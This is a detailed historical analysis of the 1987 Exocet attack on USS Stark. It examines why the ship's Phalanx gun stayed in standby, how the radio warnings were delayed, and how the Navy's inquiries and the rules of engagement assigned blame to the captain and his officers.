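# Accountability for not enabling automatic defences in the attack on USS Stark, 1987

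## The attack on USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate on patrol in the Persian Gulf. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died. Stark never fired a weapon. Its Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun, could find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself, but it stayed in standby throughout. In that mode it had power but was neither engaging targets by itself nor ready to fire on order. People are usually held accountable for an air defence weapon when it destroys something it should have spared, but the Navy blamed Stark's captain and officers for failings that included not making the gun ready.

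### The war in the Gulf

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and the land war soon became a long stalemate. At sea, Iran's navy and air force confined the Iraqi navy to port and stopped Iraq from shipping oil through the Gulf, according to *No Higher Honor* (Cox, 2018). Iraq still had aircraft and plenty of French-made Exocet missiles, which it used against ships carrying Iranian oil. From 1984 Iran retaliated by attacking neutral ships, many of them bound for Kuwait with goods that went on overland to Iraq. According to a count published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1988), Iraq made 283 attacks on ships between 1981 and 1987, and Iran made 168. The combined total more than doubled from 47 in 1985 to 111 in 1986.

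Iraqi pilots routinely flew at night down the Kuwaiti and Saudi side of the Gulf, out of reach of Iranian radar. At a planned point they turned east toward Iran, switched on their radar, dropped low and sped up. Then they fired at any large blip in the zone off the Iranian coast that ordinary shipping had been warned to avoid. Pilots were supposed to identify the target first, but according to Cox few did, because they worried more about Iranian fighters. American naval staffs called such a flight a "ship attack profile", and through 1986 and early 1987 the flights reached further and further south.

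The American ships in the area belonged to the Middle East Force, a small command. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Bernsen, Harold J. (Hal), Rear Adm., USN (Ret.)*, which introduces the memoir of the force's commander, describes his post as almost completely diplomatic at first, until the tanker attacks gradually made its holder a combat commander. Kuwait had asked for foreign protection for its tankers. The Soviet Union had answered first, and the United States did not want it to gain influence in the Gulf. On 7 March 1987, according to the chronology in the Strauss Center's *Strait of Hormuz*, the United States announced that it would put Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag, which would let American warships defend them. The escorts did not begin until July, so Stark had no convoy to guard in May. It was on a radar picket station, where a ship watches the sky and sea and reports what it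 finds.

The Americans expected trouble from Iran. Iraq was "practically an ally", according to a U.S. Naval Institute essay, since the American force was there to defend states that backed the Iraqi war effort. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day. Over the previous nine months they had flown some 330 anti-ship missions and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. The crews of the American AWACS radar planes over Saudi Arabia, which tracked everything in the air for hundreds of miles, labelled the Iraqi flights "strike support general", not "hostile". According to the essay, the force's commander worried chiefly about mines and political incidents, and shooting down a friendly Iraqi plane would have been a bad political incident.

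The command had nonetheless told its ships that these aircraft were dangerous. The Sharp report, the Navy's formal investigation of the attack (redacted copy, U.S. Navy 2018), details the warnings. At a briefing in Djibouti on 28 February, staff officers told Stark that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that indiscriminate attack was a significant danger. Messages of 14 and 16 May reported new Iraqi flights in the central Gulf, and the second again raised the possibility of an indiscriminate attack. Stark's captain attended an intelligence briefing on those flights the day before his ship was hit, and Iraqi aircraft flew two more on the morning of the 17th. The Iraqis were "friendly" only in the sense that Iraq had no wish to hit an American ship. Their pilots had a poor record of checking what they were shooting at.

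### The ship and its officers

Stark was an Oliver Hazard Perry-class guided-missile frigate based at Mayport, Florida. Besides the Phalanx, it had Standard anti-aircraft missiles, a 76 mm gun, heavy machine guns, and launchers for chaff, reflective material that draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship. The crew ran the sensors and weapons from the combat information centre (CIC), a room of consoles one deck below the bridge.

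Captain Glenn Brindel commanded the ship. Lieutenant Commander Raymond Gajan, the executive officer, was second in command and had written authority to direct the officer on watch in the CIC in an emergency and to take over if he judged it necessary. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief was on watch there on the evening of the attack as tactical action officer (TAO), the officer authorised to direct the ship in combat in the captain's absence. Brindel had certified him for the job in writing. An ensign under Moncrief was serving as both CIC watch officer and weapons control officer.

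The ship was in Readiness Condition III, which keeps a third of the crew at battle stations. *U.S.S. 'Stark' Battle Damage and Fire Protection Lessons Learned* (Darwin, 1988) calls this a normal wartime steaming condition. Cox writes that the ship was in Condition IV, ordinary peacetime steaming, but the same passage misdates the attack to March, and the Sharp report, like Darwin, gives Condition III.

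### The evening of 17 May

Stark left Bahrain at about eight in the morning. Around eight in the evening, an AWACS plane picked up an Iraqi aircraft heading south over the Gulf, some 200 nautical miles from the ship, and passed the track on through the destroyer Coontz. At about 8:15, Brindel stopped in the CIC, where the watch briefed him on the aircraft. Before leaving, he told Moncrief to keep a close eye on it and reminded him that recent Iraqi sorties had been going further south.

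Much of the crew's attention was on the engines. At 2024 Stark began a full-power run, and Brindel went up to the bridge a few minutes later. By about 2045 he knew that the aircraft was roughly 120 miles to the north-west and flying a ship attack profile toward Stark. Around 2050 the technician who operated the Phalanx and one of the fire-control radars went to the toilet. The senior technician on watch had given him permission, but neither man told Moncrief.

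Coontz had been reporting the aircraft's position every few minutes, and at 2055 Brindel asked from the bridge why the CIC did not have it on its own radar. An operator switched the air-search radar to its 80-mile setting. By then the engineers had told the bridge that the power run had been short and not entirely successful, and at about 2057 Brindel went to his cabin. The radar picked up the aircraft at 2058, about 70 miles out, but nobody told Brindel.

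For the next few minutes the watch in the CIC did little but monitor the aircraft closely, assuming that it would fly past. One operator tracked it continuously while another prepared to write down data for the report the ship would have to send afterwards. At 2102 the operator told Moncrief that on its present course the aircraft would pass within four miles of the ship. At 2103, when it was 43 miles away, the operator asked permission to send the standard radio warning. Moncrief answered, "No, wait".

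Gajan came in at about 2104 to discuss an administrative matter, saw that Moncrief was busy, and waited near the chart table without asking what was going on. At about the same time, the force's headquarters asked by radio whether Stark was following the aircraft. Stark's crew confirmed that they were and said they believed it was an Iraqi F-1.

At 2105 the aircraft turned toward the ship from 32.5 miles away. Its bearing then stayed almost constant as its range shrank, the radar pattern of an object on a collision course. No one in the CIC noticed until about 2107, when Moncrief saw the turn and ordered the ensign to call the captain and the operator to warn the aircraft off. The aircraft was already launching its first missile from 22.5 miles away. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, and the watch first took it for something on the surface.

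With two minutes remaining, the ensign rang Brindel's cabin and got no answer, then tried the bridge, but the captain was not there either. Moncrief sent the ensign to the weapons control console, where the ensign had to ask Gajan to get up from the chair. At 2108 the operator twice called on the "unknown aircraft" to identify itself, in words that did not match the prescribed warning, while the pilot fired the second missile. A sailor ran outside to arm the chaff launchers, which took about 45 seconds. At 2109 the lookout called "missile inbound" over the ship's telephone circuit. The call reached the bridge and a sailor wearing a headset in the CIC, but not Moncrief. A fire-control radar locked on to the aircraft at about ten miles. Then the first missile hit, and the second followed 20 to 30 seconds later. Brindel reached the CIC between the two hits.

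| Time | The aircraft | On board Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Heading south over the northern Gulf | Brindel visits the CIC and tells Moncrief to watch it |
| 2058 | About 70 miles away | Radar contact |
| 2103 | 43 miles away | Moncrief refuses a request to warn it |
| 2105 | Turns toward the ship at 32.5 miles | Nobody notices the turn |
| 2107 | Fires the first missile at 22.5 miles | Moncrief sees the turn and sends for Brindel |
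| 2108 | Fires the second missile at about 15.5 miles | Two radio warnings; a sailor arms the chaff launchers |
| 2109 | Turns away | Both missiles hit |

These times are less exact than they look. Sharp's team built the chronology from witnesses' memories and radio traffic recorded by another frigate, the Stephen W. Groves, and moved some of the recorded times forward by a minute to make them fit. The resulting times are not always consistent. One finding puts the aircraft's turn at about 2105, but according to another, Moncrief noticed the turn at about 2107, "approximately one minute" after it happened. The order of events is solid, but any argument that depends on timing to within thirty seconds is weaker.

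Rear Admiral David Rogers led a joint inquiry with the Iraqis in Baghdad, and the Pentagon released a narrative from it in June 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Claims Stark Violated War Zone, Pentagon Says* reported that the narrative put the first radio warning at 10:09 p.m. and the hits at about 10:10, an hour later than in the Sharp report. The minutes nearly agree, so the two accounts probably use different time zones rather than describe different sequences of events. Darwin puts the hits at about 2112. The dispute over the ship's position also comes from the Rogers narrative. Iraq claimed that Stark was inside the zone Iran had declared closed, while the Americans, using tracking data from several ships and the AWACS plane, placed it well outside.

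The type of aircraft that attacked Stark is in some doubt. The Sharp report identifies it as a Mirage F-1 fighter, but the version of the Mirage that Iraq used for Exocet attacks could carry only one missile, and this aircraft fired two. Cox, who briefed the Navy's leadership on intelligence at the time, recalls a long debate about this and thinks that the Iraqis could have adapted a Mirage. Cooper argues in *In 1987, a Secret Iraqi Warplane Struck an American Frigate* that the aircraft was a Falcon 50 business jet, which the French had fitted with the Mirage's radar and two missile mounts and delivered to Iraq that February. The account is detailed, but it relies on a pilot whom Cooper does not name, and the American investigators never got to interview the pilot. The type of aircraft matters little to the case against Stark's officers, because both types carried the same radar and the watch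 in the CIC believed that it was following an armed Iraqi Mirage.

### The losses

All 37 dead were enlisted men, and most of them were in or near their bunks. Hunt and Arevalo (2022), writing for the Navy's historical office, count another 21 wounded. Cox and Cooper both say that 29 men died at once and eight later of their injuries. The Sharp report's record of the recovery fits poorly with this account, because a team had taken 35 bodies off the ship by the end of 19 May. If eight men did die later, nearly all of them must have died on board.

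The first missile did more damage than the second, although its warhead failed to explode. It came through the port side about ten feet above the waterline, broke the main that supplied water for firefighting on that side, and split in two. The pieces tore through the crew's sleeping quarters and across the ship, scattering burning rocket propellant. The largest part came to rest about 80 feet from the hole. Exocet propellant contains its own oxidiser, so it needs no air to burn, and it burns at 3,000 to 3,500°F (roughly 1,650 to 1,930°C). The pilot had fired from well inside the missiles' range, so their motors had not used up their fuel. The Sharp report estimates 300 pounds of propellant from each missile. The second warhead exploded only three to five feet inside the hull, and much of its force went back out through the side.

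In some respects the second missile did at least as much harm as the first. Darwin points out that its blast destroyed three valves that the crew needed to isolate the broken main and tore a hole that fed air to the fire. The U.S. Naval Institute's essay overstates the case when it says that the second missile caused the casualties, since the Sharp report records three dead in the chief petty officers' quarters whom the heat or flame of the first missile had apparently killed. Any estimate of what stopping just one missile would have saved depends on how many deaths each caused, and the published findings do not settle that.

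The fire spread up from the sleeping quarters into the electronics room and then into the CIC. The crew had no water pressure forward, so they could not flood the missile magazine. They cooled it with hoses instead, helped by a passing salvage tug. They had the main fires out by the evening of 18 May, and no one died or was seriously injured fighting them. The first repair estimate, based on a damage assessment team's findings, was $142 million, of which $77 million was for the work and $65 million for government-supplied equipment. The estimate had a margin of 40 per cent either way.

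### The two inquiries

Two American inquiries examined the crew's conduct, while Rogers's team in Baghdad was to find out how the pilot had come to attack. General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the region, appointed Sharp to investigate on 19 May. Sharp and six officers reached Bahrain the next day, held formal hearings from 26 May to 5 June on ships moored alongside Stark, and reported on 12 June. Brindel, Gajan, Moncrief and the ensign were formal parties to the investigation.

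The other inquiry came from Congress. Staff of the House Armed Services Committee spent about three days in Bahrain while Sharp's hearings were under way, and the committee's 30-page *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987) came out that June. The four officers declined to talk to the House staff on their lawyers' advice, so the staff questioned only enlisted men, whereas the Navy questioned all the participants. An enlisted operator could describe what the screens showed and what orders he heard. The Sharp report is the better source on why Moncrief said "wait" and what Brindel expected the watch to do while he was in his cabin, because only those two officers could explain this.

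Sharp's report has its own limits. Fire gutted the CIC and, according to *The Tanker War Part 2* (2025) on the naval history site Naval Gazing, destroyed the records of the ship's radar-warning receiver. The investigators therefore depended heavily on its operators to establish what it had detected. Sharp also limited his investigation to the ship. Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy, endorsed that focus in July and wrote that others were separately examining the larger questions about the chain of command. The lack of findings about Brindel's superiors therefore does not mean that the report cleared them.

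The copy now public is also incomplete. The Navy blacked out most names, many of the findings on sensors and weapons, and the opinions, in which Sharp judged what the facts meant and who was at fault. A few of those opinions survive because journalists and naval writers quoted an unclassified version that the Navy released in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the ship's weapons, "if properly employed", could have defended it. The findings are mostly enough to show what happened aboard Stark without the opinions, but the surviving evidence of why the Navy held particular men responsible is a handful of quoted sentences and the punishments that followed.

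## What state the Phalanx was in

Three days after the attack, Brindel told reporters that the Phalanx had been in manual mode and that the crew were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit. Sharp's team concluded that it had been in standby the whole time. According to an essay published the following year, it was off until the last minute. These accounts imply quite different failures, but the difference is hard to see without knowing how the gun works in each mode.

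### How the gun works

Stark carried a single Phalanx. The crew first test-fired it in December 1982, with a burst of 93 rounds, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Stark (FFG-31)*. The gun is a six-barrelled 20 mm Vulcan, mounted beneath a dome containing its own radar. Phalanx combines searching, tracking and firing in one mount, while many close-in weapons depend on separate systems for these tasks, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*. It needs no help from the ship's other sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In principle, Stark's Phalanx could have picked up a missile that the operators of the air-search radar and the radar-warning receiver had missed.

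NavWeaps dates the second version of the gun, Block 1, to 1988, so Stark must have had the original Block 0. According to Naval Gazing's *Phalanx* (2021), one of the two radar antennas in the gun's dome sweeps the area around the ship and usually picks up a target at about 6,000 yards (5.5 km). An Exocet flies at roughly 600 miles an hour, or 290 yards a second, so at that distance it is about 20 seconds from the ship.

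The gun's computer then decides whether the object is a threat. It judges by the object's movement and ignores the coded signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. The Block 0 radar sometimes misjudged speed because a helicopter's blades could make the helicopter seem to be approaching much faster than it was. But speed alone does not make something a target. In February 1991 Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the battleship Missouri, and neither came close enough to trigger the ship's Phalanx. Later analysis showed that the gun had been tracking and would have fired at a real threat.

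At about 4,600 yards the second antenna starts to track the target more precisely, and the mount turns to point at it. A Block 0 mount turns at 100 degrees a second, and the whole system takes about three seconds to react to a new target. The system opens fire at about 2,000 yards, at 3,000 rounds a minute. The rounds are solid metal darts about half an inch thick, meant to pierce the missile's warhead and set off its fuse.

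NavWeaps gives the Phalanx's maximum effective range as 1,625 yards, which is consistent with opening fire at 2,000 yards because the missile keeps approaching while the rounds are in the air. A round leaves the barrel at 3,650 feet per second. Ignoring drag, it would meet a 600 mph missile after about 1.3 seconds, roughly 1,600 yards from the ship.

The tracking antenna follows the outgoing rounds as well as the missile. The computer calculates how far the rounds are from the missile as they pass and adjusts the aim to bring that distance to zero. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. Without it, a gun with a miscalculated aim would repeat the error with every round. Naval Gazing cites estimates that it makes the gun about ten times as lethal. The gun then assesses whether it has destroyed the target and, if so, stops firing. A full Block 0 magazine of 989 rounds lasts about 20 seconds,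 and two men need 10 to 30 minutes to reload it.

### Standby, manual and automatic

An operator controls the gun from a panel in the CIC, and a second panel elsewhere in the ship allows local control. In automatic mode the gun runs through the whole sequence by itself, from search to cease-fire, although the operator can override it and break off an engagement. NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships and their weapons, says close-in weapons are designed to respond faster than people can.

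In manual mode the gun still searches, evaluates and tracks. When it identifies a threat, the panel shows a recommendation to fire, but the gun does not shoot until the operator orders it to. An official quoted in the Associated Press story *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, published in the Los Angeles Times, said that in manual the gun "would not have fired, but it should have provided alarms". The operator has little time to respond, because an Exocet covers the distance from 4,600 yards to 2,000 in about nine seconds, or roughly 290 yards a second.

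A gun in standby is powered but idle until someone switches it to manual or automatic. The Sharp report does not define the term in its findings, but uses it there in much the same way for one of the ship's fire-control radars. That radar was "operational and in stand-by", and the crew never used it to track the aircraft or the missiles.

| State | What the gun does | What a person must do before it can fire |
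|---|---|---|
| Standby | Has power but engages nothing | Put it into automatic, or put it into manual and then order it to fire |
| Manual | Searches, evaluates, tracks and recommends firing | Order it to fire |
| Automatic | Searches, evaluates, tracks, fires and corrects its aim | Nothing |

### The conflicting accounts

Brindel told reporters in Bahrain on 20 May that the ship's defences had been fully operational, but that the crew had had only a few seconds to use them after a lookout saw the missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said the Phalanx was normally in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. The crew were switching it to automatic when the first missile struck and knocked out the ship's electronics.

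In finding 66 of the report, as released by the U.S. Navy, Sharp concluded that neither of two men had brought the gun into "AAW Manual", the anti-air version of manual mode. The Navy blacked out their names, but one was a lieutenant, almost certainly Moncrief, and the other was probably the senior fire-control technician on watch. Sharp also found that the gun was in standby "during the entire attack", and the report's summary describes it as "still in stand-by" when the attack came.

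The account in the 1988 U.S. Naval Institute essay is different and not entirely consistent. According to the essay, the Phalanx was "turned off" while Stark was on picket duty, and Moncrief put it in standby at about 2108. It then began to search for targets, though there is no indication that it detected the missiles. Elsewhere in the essay, however, Moncrief "did no more than arm the chaff launchers", which would mean that he did nothing to the Phalanx. Later accounts also differ. According to Naval Gazing (2025), the crew switched the gun to standby to warm it up, whereas a 2021 article on the same site attributes the standby setting to fear of an accidental engagement.

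The evidence favours Sharp. Brindel was describing events in a room he had not been in, and he spoke before the hearings began. Some of what he said was wrong. He put two or three minutes between the second radio warning and the lookout's sighting of the missile, but Sharp's chronology leaves only about a minute. Not all the defences were operational, either, because the system that automatically detected and tracked contacts on the air-search radar was out of service.

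Brindel's account also requires that someone was at the controls of the Phalanx. The Phalanx operator was still out of the CIC, and the senior technician spent part of the last minute locking a fire-control radar on to the aircraft. Sharp's findings don't mention anyone else operating the gun.

Sharp had better means of finding out what state the Phalanx was in. His team questioned the officers and technicians, and it asked the Navy's engineering command and laboratories for help with technical questions, including which modes several of the ship's systems had been in that night. The Navy blacked out the list of systems, but it probably included the Phalanx. The fire had spared the gun's local control station, so the specialists could examine it. Most of the findings about the CIC cite a page of testimony, but Finding 66 cites two exhibits that are not in the released copy, so outsiders cannot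 check its basis.

The Navy had a reason to prefer the finding that the crew had left the gun in standby. It had fitted Phalanx to most of its major warships, so a failure of the gun would have been more embarrassing. But the report also describes a wiring fault in Stark's gun, which would have been odd to include if the aim was to protect the weapon's reputation.

The Phalanx gave no warning, which also fits Sharp's account but is weaker evidence for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* reported that, in the weeks after the attack, investigators wanted to know why the gun had not detected the missiles. If it was in manual, as Brindel said, it should have sounded an alarm, so its silence suggested a malfunction. In standby, a working gun could have been silent. But a gun in manual could also have been silent because of a fault, or because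 the missiles approached through its blind arc.

By early June the Pentagon had still not told the public which mode the Phalanx was in. Its narrative from the Baghdad inquiry, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1987), described all of Stark's weapons systems as "operational" without specifying whether the Phalanx was turned on. A gun in standby can be operational, so this statement and Brindel's similar one are weak evidence that it was ready to fire.

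The Naval Institute essay is harder to dismiss than Brindel's press conference, because it draws on the fuller version of the Sharp report released in 1987. The summary of the public copy mentions that Moncrief tried to make the ship readier for combat in the last minutes, but too late. The Navy blacked out the text that follows. Perhaps he gave an order about the Phalanx that nobody managed to carry out. That would explain both the essay's entry for 2108 and Brindel's belief that the crew were switching modes, and it would be compatible with finding 66, but it is a guess. The essay gives no source for its claim that the gun was off until 2108, and the claim is hard to reconcile with "still" in the summary and "entire" in the finding. According to both the essay and the Sharp report, the gun was in standby when the missiles arrived.

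### The story about the captain's question

Sharp's findings make it unlikely that the captain asked whether the gun was "live" and the crew misunderstood him, as a popular story about the attack claims. Brindel stopped in the CIC nearly an hour before the missiles hit, and he testified that the conversation there was about the Iraqi aircraft. Later, from the bridge, he asked about radar contact. According to the Sharp report, he then went to his cabin and stayed there until the first missile hit.

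Other people's actions also suggest that Brindel was not in the CIC. At 2107 Moncrief told the ensign to telephone Brindel, which he would hardly have done if Brindel had been in the room. After the first hit, a lieutenant stepping out of the CIC saw Brindel coming out of his stateroom, which was on the same deck and just forward of the CIC. Nobody answered when the ensign rang the cabin, which is odd and which the published findings do not explain, but the unanswered call does not show that Brindel was in the CIC.

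The best support for the story is Brindel's statement to reporters on 20 May that he had been in the ship's command centre (CIC) during the raid. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, published that July, reports that he later told congressional investigators he had been in his quarters and Moncrief had been in charge of the CIC. The newspaper may have confused the two inquiries, since Brindel had refused to talk to the House staff in Bahrain. But Sharp's finding that he went to his cabin also cites Brindel's own testimony. His earlier statement was not necessarily a lie, because he reached the CIC between the two hits and was there for part of the attack. By then, asking about the gun could not have helped against the first missile, and the second was at most 30 seconds away.

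There was a misunderstanding on board about the ship's state of alert. Brindel believed that Stark was in Condition III Yellow. Moncrief believed that it was in Condition III White, a lower state of alert, as did the ensign and one of the radar operators. According to the Naval Institute essay, this was why the ensign had not set up the weapons control console for Yellow. The same misunderstanding may have led Brindel to assume that the Phalanx was readier than it was, in which case what he told reporters about manual mode was an honest mistake.

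### Three separate omissions

The Naval Institute essay faults Moncrief because he "had not put her Phalanx on auto" before the first missile hit. That is true, but Sharp found that nobody had even taken the gun out of standby, let alone set it to manual or automatic. These are three separate decisions with different arguments for and against them, even though one movement of a switch may take the gun out of standby and put it into manual.

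In standby, the Phalanx cannot fire, and the crew do not get the alarm from its radar, which works independently of the ship's other sensors. In manual, the crew have the alarm and can fire the gun, but a person has to give the order. In automatic, the gun can fire without that order. Had the Phalanx been in manual and its operator hesitated two seconds too long, the dispute would have been about whether Brindel should have trusted the machine to fire by itself. Because it was in standby, even an operator who reacted instantly would have had to change the mode before firing.

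Fear of shooting down the wrong aircraft is a reason to avoid automatic, but a poor reason to choose standby over manual, because a gun in manual cannot fire until someone orders it to. Naval Gazing's explanation, that Stark's gun was in standby because it might attack something by accident, therefore does not adequately justify standby. Brindel defended manual, which he described as the ship's normal setting, and never defended standby. By his own standard, the gun should have been at least one step readier than Sharp found it.

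## What the rules of engagement required

An omission is blameworthy only if someone had a duty to act. On an American warship in the Gulf, that duty came mainly from the rules of engagement, the orders governing when and how a unit may or must use force. A captain can fall short of his own usual practice without breaching a duty, so Brindel's stated preference for manual mode does not settle whether he was to blame for the gun being in standby.

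### The rules in force on 17 May

Stark's rules came from the Middle East Force's standing operation order and from a message that the force's commander sent on 21 August 1986. Finding 5 of the Sharp report gives extracts from both. The U.S. Navy blacked out some of them in the released version, but the main points are still readable.

A commander had "not only the right, but also the responsibility to take all possible measures" and precautions to protect his unit. Because this was a responsibility as well as a right, failing to act could be an offence. He could defend his ship against an imminent threat without waiting to be attacked, and he was not to read anything in the rules, or any gap in them, as preventing this. The force he used had to be necessary and proportional.

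Other extracts required a ship to ask any potentially hostile contact for its identity and intentions, on the distress frequencies or by any other means, and to keep asking until it got a satisfactory reply or the time came for a warning. If radio calls got no response, the crew had to attract attention some other way. The commander wrote, "Do not stop after just one step", but the Navy blacked out his list of further steps. The last extract reads: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

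That last sentence rules out the idea that a ship in peacetime had to take the first hit before defending itself. But it states a purpose and contains no instruction for the watch in the CIC about any particular switch. None of the legible extracts mentions the Phalanx or any weapon's mode. Taken literally, "all possible measures" would have kept every American ship in the Gulf at battle stations around the clock with its gun in automatic, which nobody expected. The sensible reading is that precautions should increase with the threat.

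On that reading, it is fairly easy to derive a duty to take the gun out of standby as a known Iraqi attack flight approached, because manual mode added almost no risk to anyone else. A duty to select automatic is much harder to find in the text. Sharp also seems to have judged the crew against manual, because finding 66 is about the failure to put the gun into "AAW Manual", which would be an odd way to put it if he thought the rules required automatic. The published findings do not establish a duty to use automatic, though he may have said more in the redacted opinions, and the ship's own combat doctrine may have specified a mode.

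### The radio warnings

The duty to warn aircraft is much clearer. The officer who briefed Stark on the rules in Djibouti said that ships had to identify themselves to unknown aircraft and give their own position, to reduce the risk of an indiscriminate attack. The message of August 1986 prescribed the wording. Sharp's team compared that wording with a recording of what Stark's radar operator said at 2108.

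| Part of the message | Prescribed first request | Stark's first call | Stark's second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's own course, speed and altitude | Yes | No | No |
| That the caller is a U.S. Navy warship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That the ship is in international waters | Yes | No | No |
| The ship's bearing and range from the aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A request to identify itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
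| A request to state its intentions | Yes | No | Yes |

The delay probably mattered more than the missing words, because the first missile was already in the air by the time of the calls. Without the course, speed and altitude, a pilot might not have realised that the call was meant for him. But both calls mentioned the American warship 12 miles ahead, which was the fact most likely to stop an Iraqi pilot who had no wish to hit one.

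If an aircraft failed to answer and kept coming, the ship was supposed to send a sterner message, warning the pilot that he was "standing into danger" and might face American defensive measures, and telling him to turn at once to a stated course. Stark never sent it, and the crew had perhaps a minute left by the time the pilot had ignored the first request.

They had lost the time for that second message at 2103, when Moncrief told the radar operator to wait. According to a Miami Herald story collected in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012), a congressman investigating the attack said that Moncrief had dismissed two such suggestions from a petty officer. Sharp's published findings record only one. Moncrief probably meant to send the warning eventually, because the watch was already getting ready to write the report that a ship had to file after warning an aircraft. But the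 rule was meant to get a warning to the pilot before he chose a target.

Fear of a diplomatic incident cannot explain the delay, because a radio call could not have killed anyone and made a mistaken shooting by either side less likely.

### Hostile intent

The central term in the rules on opening fire was hostile intent, the threat of imminent attack, which permits force before the attack begins. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's *A Report to the Congress on Security Arrangements in the Persian Gulf* (1987) gives the fullest public definition. An aircraft shows hostile intent if it manoeuvres into a position from which it could fire a missile at a ship, or locks a fire-control radar on to the ship. Launching the missile is a hostile act.

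Weinberger's report came out a month after the attack, when the rules had already changed, so its definition of hostile intent may be broader than the one Brindel was working with. But Brindel knew the concept. Three days after the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times, he told reporters that Iraqi aircraft counted as friendly under the rules and that he could fire only if they showed hostile intent.

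By Weinberger's definition, this aircraft showed hostile intent. The Sharp report gives the Exocet a nominal range of 38 nautical miles, and the aircraft was 32.5 miles from Stark when it turned toward the ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's 1988 essay, the aircraft's radar locked on to Stark for several seconds at 2102 and again shortly before the first hit. Under these rules, Stark could have fired at the aircraft by 2105 at the latest.

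The definition would also have covered many flights that ended harmlessly, because an armed Mirage 30 miles away is always in a position to fire. Iraqi and Iranian aircraft had often locked their radars on to American ships and then veered off when warned, and a captain who shot at all of them would have started the incident that everyone wanted to avoid. So the rules permitted force but left the captain to judge when to use it. A 1989 article on rules of engagement, also from the U.S. Naval Institute, argues that no wording can remove the need for that judgment. The only clear line is an opponent firing first, and before that the person on the scene has to decide.

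The Phalanx exists mainly to deal with opponents who have already committed a hostile act. Once a missile is incoming, nobody needs to guess what the pilot intends. A captain could reasonably refuse to shoot at an Iraqi Mirage 20 miles away and still have no reason to hold fire on its missile at 2,000 yards. He has to judge the pilot's intent before firing on an aircraft, but whether to let the gun fire by itself depends on how reliable it is, particularly on how well it can tell a missile from a harmless aircraft. Much of the argument about restraint in 1987 failed to separate these two decisions.

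A ship that refrains from shooting first at aircraft for the sake of peace has to rely more on the gun, its last line of defence. An official quoted in an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times said that a ship at war would destroy the aircraft before it could fire, because "we do not want to fight a missile".

### The case for leaving automatic off

A week after the attack, Colonel Harry Summers, in *Stark Tragedy*, argued that Brindel would have been derelict to put the Phalanx in automatic. Summers, who had written a book on American strategy in Vietnam, borrowed a principle from Clausewitz: a critic should judge a commander by what he knew at the time and ignore how things turned out. His argument runs roughly like this:

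1. The rules of engagement were strict, and their purpose was to minimise the chance of a diplomatic incident.
2. Friendly aircraft were common in the region.
3. A Phalanx in automatic was more likely to shoot one of them down.
4. No American warship in the Gulf had ever come under attack, so Brindel had no reason to expect that this aircraft would be different.

The principle is sound, and it is the right one for deciding whether Brindel was at fault. The premises are weaker.

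The rules also made the captain responsible for protecting his ship, so they were less one-sided than Summers suggests, although the command was certainly concerned about avoiding an incident. Sharp concluded, in an opinion quoted in the Naval Institute's 1988 essay, that the rules were sufficient for Stark to warn the aircraft and then, if necessary, defend itself "without absorbing the first hit". As an admiral reviewing the Navy's own rules, Sharp had some reason to find them adequate, but their text supports him, at least on what a captain was allowed to do.

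Friendly aircraft were common, but most never came near enough for the Phalanx to shoot at. The CIC watch had predicted that this aircraft would pass within four nautical miles, or about 8,000 yards, which is farther than the gun usually picks up a target. A Mirage flying past as expected would have been in no danger from it. Brindel described the risk more precisely, saying that the gun might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. That limits the risk to aircraft that came low and close, such as helicopters.

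The size of this risk depended on how well the gun could tell targets apart. An industry source told the Associated Press that in any mode a crew could program the Phalanx to look only for certain things, such as an object moving at the speed of a rocket. If so, Brindel could have used automatic fire without endangering slower traffic. But a speed setting cannot separate an Exocet from a jet flying just as fast, and the gun's radar could misjudge the speed of a helicopter. Pentagon officials refused to discuss whether the crew had used manual mode because they could not program the gun to distinguish targets. Leaving automatic mode on therefore carried some danger, and a captain could reasonably have kept it off when nothing threatening was nearby.

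Others shared the premise about expectations. On 18 May Weinberger said the most likely explanation for the ship's inaction was that there had been no reason to believe an Iraqi plane would attack, the Las Vegas Review-Journal (1987) reported. The AWACS crew had passed the aircraft on to Stark as "assumed friendly, assumed Iraqi", according to the Pentagon narrative quoted in the Los Angeles Times. But a friendly pilot can attack by mistake, as the command had warned. In February its staff had taught Stark's officers how to recognise a ship attack profile. On 14 May the staff said they expected such flights in the central Gulf to continue for another two weeks. On the night of the attack, Coontz told everyone on the radio circuit that this aircraft was flying a ship attack profile.

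Summers also overlooked the importance of the warnings in his history of safe encounters. By his own account, the earlier pilots had veered off when warned. He thought that Stark had also warned this pilot, but the warning came after the first missile launch. The earlier encounters were good evidence that a pilot would turn away if warned, but much weaker evidence that he would do so without a warning.

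Summers adds that even if radar had detected the missiles, Brindel would have had only about 60 seconds to convince himself that the attack was real, alert the crew and switch the gun from manual to automatic. He means this as an excuse, and it is a fair one for what happened after the launch. But if a crew cannot count on making the switch in that time, the captain has to decide beforehand whether he wants automatic fire, or at least what should prompt someone to select it.

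A larger problem with his defence is that he never addresses standby, because he accepted Brindel's statement that the gun was in manual.

### The near-shootdown

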